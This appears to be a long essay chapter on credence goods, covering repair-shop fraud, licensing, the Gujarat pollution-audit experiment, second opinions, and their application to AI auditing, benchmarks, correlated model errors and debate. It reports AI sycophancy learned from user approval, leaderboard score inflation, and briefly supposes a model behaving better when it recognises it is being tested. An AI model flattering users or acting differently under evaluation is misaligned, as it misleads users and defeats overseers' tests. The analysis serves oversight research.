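The bad-reputation argument applies less easily to subscribers, who come back often and can try a system before they trust it. It applies better when the public judges a developer by a few alarming transcripts. A developer that fears such publicity has a reason to make its model refuse legitimate requests that look bad out of context, just as the mechanic refuses to replace a worn-out engine.

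### Why agreement looks like competence

An adviser who wants to seem clever has a reason to tell clients what they already believe. Wolitzky traces the idea to work by Scharfstein and Stein on financial advisers. Suppose a client is 90% sure that investment A is better than B. Half of all advisers are excellent and always identify the better one, and the rest are right 60% of the time. If they all report honestly, an excellent adviser recommends B in only 10% of cases and an ordinary one in 42%. The client should therefore conclude that an adviser who recommends B has a 19% chance of being excellent, compared with 61% for one who recommends A. So an adviser whose analysis favours B can protect her reputation by recommending A.

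Later results might correct the client's opinion of the seller, but with a credence good they often don't. A user who thinks his business plan is sound and asks an AI system to assess it may reasonably take disagreement as a sign that the system is poor. If the developer trains its models on such judgements, the models can learn to agree with users. The user then faces the same danger as the laptop owner who blamed the main board, even if nobody intends to cheat him.

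Public leaderboards collect these judgements on a large scale. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks the models by these votes. Hiding the names prevents a famous developer from winning on its reputation alone, but voters still can't reward an accurate answer over one that merely sounds plausible unless they can tell which is accurate.

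Developers can also improve their leaderboard rankings without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions received scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, this selection also favours the style voters like most.

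In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users in a trial before the release had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

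Friendliness was a useful clue in the Berlin repair shops because polite staff also tended to charge fair prices. Training on approval can break that connection by making a model more agreeable without improving its answers. The GPT-4o update made the model so agreeable that users complained, which gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to withdraw it. Users would not have complained about a milder version that they enjoyed.

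## Licensing, certification and audit

Customers who can't judge an expert's work can rely on someone who can. A licensing board decides who may practise, an examiner certifies that a mechanic understands engines, and an auditor checks the mechanic's finished repairs.

A licence is required to enter a profession, and it mostly measures training. A doctor has to finish medical school and pass her exams before she may treat anyone. Certification is a signal that buyers may use or ignore. In most American states anyone may repair cars, but a mechanic can earn a certificate by passing voluntary exams, which measure her ability on the day she takes them. An audit measures what a seller did for actual customers.

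An expert can be licensed and certified and still cheat. The Swiss dentists who recommended unnecessary fillings had all trained as dentists. A licence makes a dentist less likely to misread an X-ray, but it doesn't change what she earns from an unnecessary filling.

### The case for professional standards

Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, noted that a patient can't try out a treatment before buying it and knows much less than his doctor about what it will do. He argued that society deals with this partly through strict requirements for entering the profession, which reduce the patient's uncertainty about the quality of his doctor. He found this explanation more convincing than the theory that doctors had built a monopoly to raise their incomes. But he also saw that a single standard can be too low for a specialist who does complicated work and too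 high for someone who does only simple tasks.

Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) applied Akerlof's argument about used cars to professionals. If patients can't tell good doctors from bad ones, both earn the same fee, and the good ones may find better-paid work elsewhere. A minimum standard removes the worst doctors, which raises the average quality, so patients will pay more, and the higher fee brings some of the good doctors back.

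A minimum standard can make trade possible in Akerlof's used-car market, where quality ranged from 0 to 2 and nothing was sold. Suppose an inspector bans the worst third of the cars, those with a quality below 2/3. The remaining cars have an average quality of 4/3. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so they are willing to pay 2, and at that price all the remaining owners are willing to sell.

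Now suppose that the owners of the best cars set the standard at 1. The average quality rises to 1.5 and the price can rise to 2.25, so these owners earn more than before. But the standard now bans half of all cars, and the total gain from trade is about 16% lower than under the milder standard. Leland similarly concluded that professions that regulate themselves may set their standards too high or too low, but he thought too high was more likely.

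A standard can screen for a doctor's competence, which is more or less fixed, like a car's quality, but it can't screen for her honesty with a particular patient.

### What licensing costs

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman objected that the medical profession used licensing to limit the number of doctors and keep fees high. He argued that if patients lack information, certification can supply it without preventing anyone from practicing.

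*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) estimates how licensing rules for nurse practitioners affect price and quality. These nurses have more training than ordinary nurses and can do some of a doctor's work. American states differ in how much nurse practitioners may do without a doctor's supervision, and many states have relaxed their rules. Using insurance claims, Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child by 3% to 16%. They found no evidence that the rules affected infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

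The study's evidence on price is more convincing than its evidence on quality, which it measures using infant deaths and malpractice premiums. Few infant deaths depend on a routine check-up, and malpractice premiums are a poor guide to the care individual doctors provide. The study also compares stricter licensing with looser licensing, so it doesn't show what would happen if anyone could practise medicine.

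The higher prices that come with licensing may even deter fraud, because they make honest work more profitable and so give a doctor more to lose if her licence can be taken away for it. This works only if the licensing board finds out about the fraud and is willing to punish a colleague.

### Certification as a credence good

A shopper who wants organic tomatoes can't inspect the farm, so he looks for a label. But he can't inspect the certifier either, and the tomatoes taste the same whether the certifier walked the fields and tested the soil or only signed a form. Certification is therefore a credence good of the same kind as organic food.

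Suppose a proper inspection costs 400, and a certifier who skips it can sell her label for 150. If shoppers trust both labels equally, even an honest farmer has a reason to buy the cheaper one, and a farmer who would fail the inspection has a much stronger reason. The careful certifier then loses both kinds of customer, unless shoppers learn which label to trust.

Certifiers have reputations to protect, but the farmer who pays them may value a reputation for leniency. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of removing that conflict of interest.

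### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants in the study had their utilities disconnected at least once, so a bad report could be expensive.

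Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

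The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These visits were called backchecks.
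- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

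The clearest example is particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. Under the old system, only 7% of auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of backcheck readings. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of backcheck readings fell in that range. The auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention, not recording the emissions of plants that carefully aimed for the limit. Some plants were cleaner than the auditors reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a standard figure than to measure a low one.

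Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it was randomly assigned to than at its other plants. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement, and it's unlikely that auditors lacked the skill or equipment to measure pollution correctly.

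The new system reduced average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution wasn't statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained above the limit. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The estimated fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

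### Which of the four changes mattered

The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence about the bonuses, which began only in the second year. Reported pollution at the plants concerned had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started, with no similar jump under the old system. The timing suggests that the bonuses caused the jump, though other events could have.

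Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough to get auditors to do real audits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more on a real audit, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor would therefore have earned more by taking the higher fee and still inventing readings. The 17,500-rupee gap between the highest and lowest pay in the second year would not have covered the extra cost either. Auditors probably also feared losing future work if they failed a backcheck.

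The parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even if someone checked a few readings. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measurement, a randomly assigned auditor would have an incentive to skip the measurements.

In both systems, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters just for the day. An AI model might similarly behave better if it recognised that it was being tested.

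Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants without any say from the regulator or the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee for an auditor they can no longer choose.

Credit ratings have the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. A company that wants to borrow usually pays an agency to rate its debt, and investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront, so a company could no longer withhold the fee after a disappointing rating, though it could still choose a different agency next time. As of 2013,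 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Who audits AI developers

Outsiders can easily prove some faults in software. In the 1980s, travel agents booked flights through a computer program run by American Airlines. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI audits by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an audit that found the program listed American's flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. Anyone with a timetable could check that, but an auditor needs an AI company's cooperation to find out whether the company has its most powerful models under control.

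Illinois was the first American state to make such audits compulsory, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must each hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's findings.

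The auditor is entitled to see all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. It must publish a summary and a copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the copy.

The law requires each developer to write its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon. The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law and followed that plan, so a developer with an undemanding plan could pass. The law also doesn't cover ordinary bad advice, because a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

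California passed two laws on 9 September 2026 that deal with auditors. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. This is certification, because developers don't have to hire one. These organisations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues a company, its having passed an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

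The second law, AB 1405, is closer to licensing. From 2029, anyone selling certain AI audits must register with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor can't negotiate for a job with the company she is auditing, and the state can remove her from the register for misconduct. Members of the public can report her, but they may have little to report if they can't tell a careful audit from a careless one.

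| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No routine recheck |
| California, SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay | The state can withdraw her designation |

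Illinois and California both forbid paying auditors according to their results, which deals with the crudest form of the conflict. An auditor can still lose next year's contract if this year's report is too harsh. In that respect, the new laws resemble the old system in Gujarat more than the experiment. AI developers attract more attention than textile plants, and a lead auditor who signs a published report has a professional reputation to protect. But few developers are large enough to need these audits, so losing one as a client could cost an auditor a large part of her income.

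Other proposals do more to widen evaluators' access than to change who chooses them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which an evaluator could examine the company's most capable models and publish her concerns, apart from confidential information, but the developer would still hire her. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that month that the authorities should be able to block the release of a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft. This would amount to licensing the model itself. A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper (2026) would have the government license and oversee the auditors, but the developers would hire them.

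In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too. An embedded evaluator can see far more than a visitor with a list of documents, but may find it harder to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain neutral once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

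Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

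A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from every large developer, assigning evaluators at random and paying a second team to repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would do less good if only two or three organisations had the necessary expertise. Backchecks would work better for test results than for judgements about whether a safety plan is adequate. A second team can run the same test on the same model and compare scores, as the colleges compared pollution readings, but there is no similar measurement to settle a disagreement about a safety plan.

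### When the test itself is wrong

Repeating a test is useful only if the test is sound. AI developers and evaluators measure ability with benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an answer key or another automatic way of marking. Buyers rarely check the problems themselves, so they also take the benchmark's quality on trust.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. An AI model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI had human programmers screen the problems in 2024, hence "Verified" in the name. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training,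 which would make their scores too high.

Stronger models helped to expose these errors. A weak model most likely fails a problem because it is hard, but when several strong models keep failing the same problem, an examiner has more reason to suspect the marking. This method finds only tests that are too strict, because when a test accepts a bad solution, models pass it and nobody has a reason to look again. Tests that are too lenient are more dangerous for a buyer, since they certify work that doesn't do the job.

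FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, needed even more correction. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Wrong answers in the key make strong candidates harder to tell apart. If 10 of 50 answers are wrong, a mathematician who solves every problem correctly scores 80%, and a weaker one who makes the same mistakes as the examiner can score higher.

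Benchmarks of medical or legal advice usually rely on expert opinion. If an AI system is more accurate than the experts and correctly disagrees with their answer key, it loses marks, and the examiners may never find out that they were wrong. In mathematics and programming, examiners can settle such a disagreement by working through the proof or running the code.

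## Second opinions

A customer who doubts an expert's advice can take the same problem to another expert. He doesn't need to understand the problem, only to notice whether the experts agree. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that some governments and insurers encourage this. Since 2016, German law has let patients get a free second opinion before certain operations that are especially prone to abuse, such as spinal surgery. Some Swiss insurers give discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who promise to get a second opinion before certain surgeries.

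A buyer who wants another opinion must pay for another diagnosis. This expense doesn't arise in the pricing model, which is based on the assumption that he always accepts treatment from the first seller he visits. Without that assumption, the option of visiting another seller can restrain a dishonest seller, but it can also eliminate the flat price that would have kept her honest.

### How a possible second visit restrains the first seller

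Suppose again that a solved problem is worth 10, the remedies cost 2 and 6, and half of all problems are major. With liability but no verifiability, sellers can cheat only by overcharging. The prices are 4 and 6, and each diagnosis costs the buyer 12/35, or about 0.34. A seller earns 2 on a minor problem if she is honest, and 4 if she calls it major and the buyer accepts. She earns nothing on a real major problem, because the price only covers her cost.

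Sellers would exaggerate every minor problem if buyers always accepted the first recommendation, but no buyer would pay for a second opinion if sellers never exaggerated. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe an equilibrium between these extremes, in which neither side can gain by behaving differently. With these numbers, sellers exaggerate 40% of minor problems. Buyers who are told they need the expensive remedy accept at once 37.5% of the time. Otherwise, they go to a second seller and accept whatever she recommends.

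A buyer who is told his problem is major is equally willing to stay or seek a second opinion. Of 100 new customers, 50 have major problems and are told so. Another 20 have minor problems that the seller exaggerates, so a buyer who hears "major" has a 20 in 70 chance that his problem is minor. If it is, a second seller will say so 60% of the time, and the buyer will pay 4 instead of 6. His expected saving is therefore 2 × 20/70 × 0.6 = 12/35, which equals the cost of the second diagnosis.

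A seller can't tell first-time visitors from second-time visitors. For every 50 buyers with minor problems on a first visit, 20 hear that the problem is major, and 12.5 of those go on to a second seller. If a seller exaggerates, 18.75 of the 50 first-time visitors accept, and so do all 12.5 second-time visitors, for a total of 31.25 out of 62.5, or half. A 50% chance of earning 4 is worth the same to her as earning 2 for certain, so she has no reason to exaggerate more or less often.

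The threat of a second visit therefore reduces fraud but doesn't end it. A quarter of buyers with minor problems still pay for the expensive remedy, some because they accept the first seller's recommendation and others because the second seller exaggerates too. The second visits cost an average of 0.15 per buyer.

The same prices also allow a worse outcome, in which every seller always exaggerates. A second opinion would then match the first, so buyers accept the first and sellers have no reason to change.

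If the cost of diagnosis rose to 0.35, a second visit would never be worthwhile at these prices. When sellers rarely exaggerate, the buyer is unlikely to uncover a lie, and when they often do, the second seller will probably lie to him too. If the cost fell to 0.1, buyers would be willing either to stay or to leave at two rates of exaggeration, about 6% and about 89%. Cheap second opinions can therefore make sellers much more honest, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

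### Why this depends on restricted prices

A seller who could set her own prices would break this equilibrium. Suppose she charges 4.40 for the cheap remedy and 7 for the expensive one. No buyer would pay her 7, because he could get the expensive remedy elsewhere for 6 plus a diagnosis cost of 0.34. Buyers can therefore trust her diagnosis, since she gains nothing by exaggerating a minor problem and liability stops her from using the cheap remedy on a major one.

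A buyer who tries this seller first expects to spend 5.71 in total, including diagnosis, compared with 5.74 if he goes to her rivals. So she attracts every new customer, even though she charges more than her rivals for a minor repair.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer rule her out by assuming a law that keeps the price of the expensive remedy between its cost and its cost plus d. They admit such a law is unrealistic. A fee schedule set by an insurer or a government could have a similar effect, so the result may fit medicine better than car repair.

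### When sellers specialise

When sellers can set their own prices, second opinions can instead split the market. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduce this result from a 1993 paper by Asher Wolinsky, whose model also has liability without verifiability. In the running example, competition under these rules led to a flat price of 4 as long as buyers stayed with the first seller. Now suppose buyers can leave and a diagnosis costs 1. A buyer who goes to a flat-price seller spends 5 in total.

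A rival now offers only the minor repair, at 2.5. A buyer who tries her first pays 1 for the diagnosis. Half the time his problem is minor and he pays her 2.5. Otherwise, he goes to a flat-price seller and spends 5 more, including a second diagnosis. His expected spending is 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.75. Going straight to a flat-price seller would cost him 5, so he prefers to try the rival first.

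The specialist makes a profit of 0.5 on each minor repair, while the flat-price sellers get only the customers she can't help. Each of those customers costs 6 to serve and pays 4, so the flat-price sellers have to raise their price to 6. Competition among specialists brings the price of a minor repair down to 2.

Buyers visit a specialist first and expect to spend 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5, which is 0.5 more than they spent with the flat price. The extra 0.5 is the cost of examining every major problem twice, or h × d. No seller can profitably bring the old price back. If one offered to fix anything for 4, buyers would still try a specialist first and bring him only the major problems.

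Specialists can undercut the flat price only if diagnosis is cheap enough, which requires

d < (1 − h)(c_H − c_L)

In the example, the limit is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Above that limit, the extra visits cost buyers more than they can save by avoiding the flat price, so the flat price remains. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that the limit is higher if sellers may refuse to treat a customer after diagnosing him. In the example, it would be 4.

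Wolinsky saw some specialisation of this kind in car repair, where backyard garages do small jobs and certified dealers do everything. If buyers could verify which remedy they received, the extra visits would be unnecessary, because competing sellers would price each remedy near its cost and a buyer would gain nothing by asking another seller.

### Sellers who keep their customers uninformed

Sellers may also respond to the threat of a second opinion by telling their customers less. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Ingela Alger and François Salanié in which a customer who learned that his problem was minor could have it treated by a cheaper seller. To prevent that, sellers tell all customers that they need the expensive treatment.

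In Obradovits and Plaickner's (2023) model, buyers can also skip the expert and try a cheap treatment on the chance that it works. Some buyers then waste money on treatments that do nothing. Making it cheaper to visit sellers doesn't always help, and the total gains can be highest when visits are expensive.

Experts also make honest mistakes. *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) finds that when sellers get better at recognising minor problems, they may also fraudulently recommend major treatments more often, which can cancel out the benefit of better diagnosis.

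### Evidence from the laboratory

In *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) tested a market with both liability and verifiability, where overtreatment was the only possible fraud. They fixed prices so that sellers earned more from the expensive treatment. When buyers could pay for a second opinion, sellers overtreated significantly less.

When second opinions were cheaper, buyers got more of them, but overtreatment didn't fall any further. Total gains from trade rose only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise the cost of the extra visits cancelled out the savings on unnecessary treatment.

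Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe another experiment, by Agarwal and colleagues, in which sellers had to make an effort to reach a correct diagnosis. Second opinions again increased trade, correct treatment and efficiency, and this time a lower cost per visit improved efficiency further.

### Evidence from repair shops, dentists and insurance agents

Real sellers have been less responsive. In *On the value of second opinions* (2021), Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues took broken desktop computers to 103 repair shops in four German cities. They had destroyed both memory modules with high voltage, so the computers wouldn't start. A university IT department thought an expert should be able to find the fault in less than ten minutes. Some customers only asked for a repair, while others also said what another shop had supposedly told them.

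| What the customer said about another shop | Shops that fixed the computer | Average price when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | €188.73 |
| It found a hardware problem | 68% | €211.73 |
| It found a hardware problem that nobody could repair | 79% | €242.30 |

The differences in the repair rate weren't statistically significant. Customers who mentioned another shop paid about 20% more on average than those who didn't, and the increase was clearest for those who repeated the false claim that the computer was beyond repair.

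Bindra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first comes from the theory, which assumes that a buyer on his second visit accepts any recommendation. In the overcharging example, the seller held back only because she couldn't tell which visit it was. If she knew it was the buyer's second visit, she could exaggerate and be sure of earning 4 instead of 2. The second explanation is that a customer who believes a false diagnosis, like the laptop owner who blamed the main board, reveals how little he knows. Under either explanation, he would do better not to mention the first opinion.

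Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that the Swiss dentists recommended unnecessary treatment on 27% of visits when the patient was expecting an online opinion and on 29% of other visits. In the audit of Indian life insurance agents, mentioning another agent's advice made no difference overall, but when that advice had been poor, the second agent's advice tended to be better. Agents may have been trying to look more competent than their rival, or they may just have avoided recommending a product the customer seemed to have rejected.

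These field studies measure how sellers react when they hear about another opinion, not what a customer gains by comparing two opinions. About a quarter of the German shops couldn't fix the computer, and Bindra and colleagues blame a lack of skill more than dishonesty. A customer whose first shop gave up had good reason to try another. If shops failed independently, only about 7% of customers would meet two failures in a row.

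Diagnoses change often in difficult medical cases. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) covers 286 patients whom primary-care staff had referred to the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The clinic's final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, was more precise in 66%, and was clearly different in 21%. Doctors tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so diagnoses of ordinary illnesses would change less often. The later diagnosis also drew on more information, and it wasn't necessarily right.

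### Asking another AI model

A user can put the same question to a second AI model in a few seconds, often for free. In the specialisation example, each visit cost 1 and duplicated diagnosis wasted 0.5 per buyer. If a visit cost 0.01, the waste would be 0.005. The user can also start a new conversation without mentioning the first answer, so the second model can't exploit it or simply agree with it.

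People can also use AI to check human sellers. In *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, DuBois and Guzman (2026) registered a trial in which about 100 people would choose among online listings for used electronics. Half would be able to consult an AI model, and the researchers planned to compare their choices with those of ten hired experts on scams. An attentive shopper can see the warning signs in the listings, such as a price that is too good to be true, so this task is easier than judging whether a mechanic's diagnosis is right.

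When a second opinion from another AI model costs almost nothing, its value depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model correctly answers 90% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clause in a tenancy agreement is enforceable.

| How their errors relate | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
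| Half of each model's errors shared | 85% | 5% | 10% | 94.4% |
| All errors shared | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If the models' errors are independent, their agreement reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2%. If they share all their errors, they always agree and the user learns nothing from a second answer, though he may feel more confident. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because the models disagree less often and he has less reason to check.

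Adding more models doesn't improve accuracy if they all make the same errors. If each model is right 90% of the time, the majority of three independent models would be right 97.2% of the time, but three that share all their errors would be right only 90% of the time, the same as one model alone.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

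Matching wrong answers raise the risk for a user who relies on agreement between models. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and both fail on 5%. If they picked their wrong answers at random, about 1.9% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If their wrong answers matched 60% of the time when both failed, about 3.4% would be. The risk also depends on how often the models fail on the same questions, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

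Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. A user who wants an independent opinion is therefore better off asking another company's model. But errors were also substantially more correlated among the more accurate models, which are the ones the user would most like to consult.

Some of this similarity may come from the questions. The study notes that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and more accurate models may tend to choose those. Errors in the answer key could also raise measured similarity, because two accurate models that both answer correctly would be counted as making the same mistake. A tempting wrong answer misleads the user just as badly whatever its cause, but errors in the key make the models look more alike than they are.

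Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025. Their measure took account of the probabilities that models gave to each answer and how often models agreed on correct answers. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

Both studies used questions with known answers, so they measured honest mistakes rather than biased advice. A bias that benefits only one developer is easier for a rival's model to expose, because the rival gains nothing from it. But two developers who charge by the token may both profit from long jobs, and two who train on users' approval may both produce models that flatter. Their models could then agree that a program needs a complete rewrite, or that a weak business plan is sound, just as sellers confirm each other's false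 advice in the equilibrium where everyone exaggerates.

### Debate in front of a weaker judge

When two models disagree, a user who can't judge the answers knows only that at least one of them is wrong. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge could reach the right answer even if he couldn't have found it himself. A debate rewards each model for finding mistakes in the other's answer, which an ordinary second opinion does not.

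In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models debated questions about a story that they could read and the judge couldn't. They could support their arguments with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

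The judges lacked the text but could understand it when someone quoted it, whereas a patient who reads his own scan has the evidence but can't interpret it. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped weaker AI judges when the debaters had read a text that the judges hadn't. In tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judges had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed, and judges sometimes did as well answering alone as they did with debate.

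Kenton and colleagues also tested consultation, in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer. The model argued for a wrong answer in half of the cases. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultation in every task. A buyer facing one persuasive seller may therefore benefit from hearing an opponent, even if debate doesn't always improve on the buyer's own judgement.

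Both experiments used models that are now more than two years old. More capable debaters might be better at explaining hard points, but also at defending false ones. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, stronger debaters made the judges somewhat more accurate. Debate can also miss errors that the models share, because if both rate the same false claim as true and can choose their sides, neither will argue against it. Assigning them opposite sides guarantees an argument, but the model assigned the correct answer must then defend something it rates as false, and it may not find the evidence that would convince the judge.

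## Separating diagnosis from treatment

A mechanic who gives a second opinion usually wants to sell the customer a repair too. The customer could instead pay an engineer who does no repairs to examine the car, and then take the engineer's report to a garage. If the engineer charges the same fee whether the car needs a fuse or a new engine, she gains nothing by recommending the engine. Similarly, in many countries doctors prescribe medicines and pharmacists sell them.

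Equal markups are supposed to make a seller just as neutral, but they reassure only customers who know the seller's costs. A car owner who gets a separate diagnosis doesn't need to know the garage's costs, because the garage no longer decides what repair he needs. He still needs some protection from the garage, which could bill him for parts it never fitted or do a lesser repair than the diagnosis recommends.

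### What a separate diagnosis costs

The garage will usually have to examine the car again before it starts work. In the running example, a seller who overtreats every minor problem wastes 2 per customer on average. If she overtreats 28% of minor problems, the rate at which the Swiss dentists recommended unnecessary fillings, the average waste is 0.56. Separation then makes buyers and sellers better off in total only if the second examination costs less than 0.56.

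Some problems also become clear only during treatment. A surgeon may discover mid-operation that the scan was misleading. If she has to stop and send the patient back to whoever diagnosed him, he may need a second operation, but if she can change the plan herself, someone who profits from the treatment is once again choosing it.

Separation also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for failures. When the car breaks down again, the garage can blame the engineer's report, and the engineer can blame the garage's repair.

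### How commissions restore the conflict

The garage in the first example earned 50 on a cheap repair and 100 on an expensive one. It could offer the engineer 25 for every customer she sends with a recommendation for the expensive repair. She would earn 25 more by lying, and the garage would earn 75 after paying her, instead of 50. The customer would be worse off than if he had gone straight to the garage, because he has also paid for the report and may trust it more than he would trust a mechanic.

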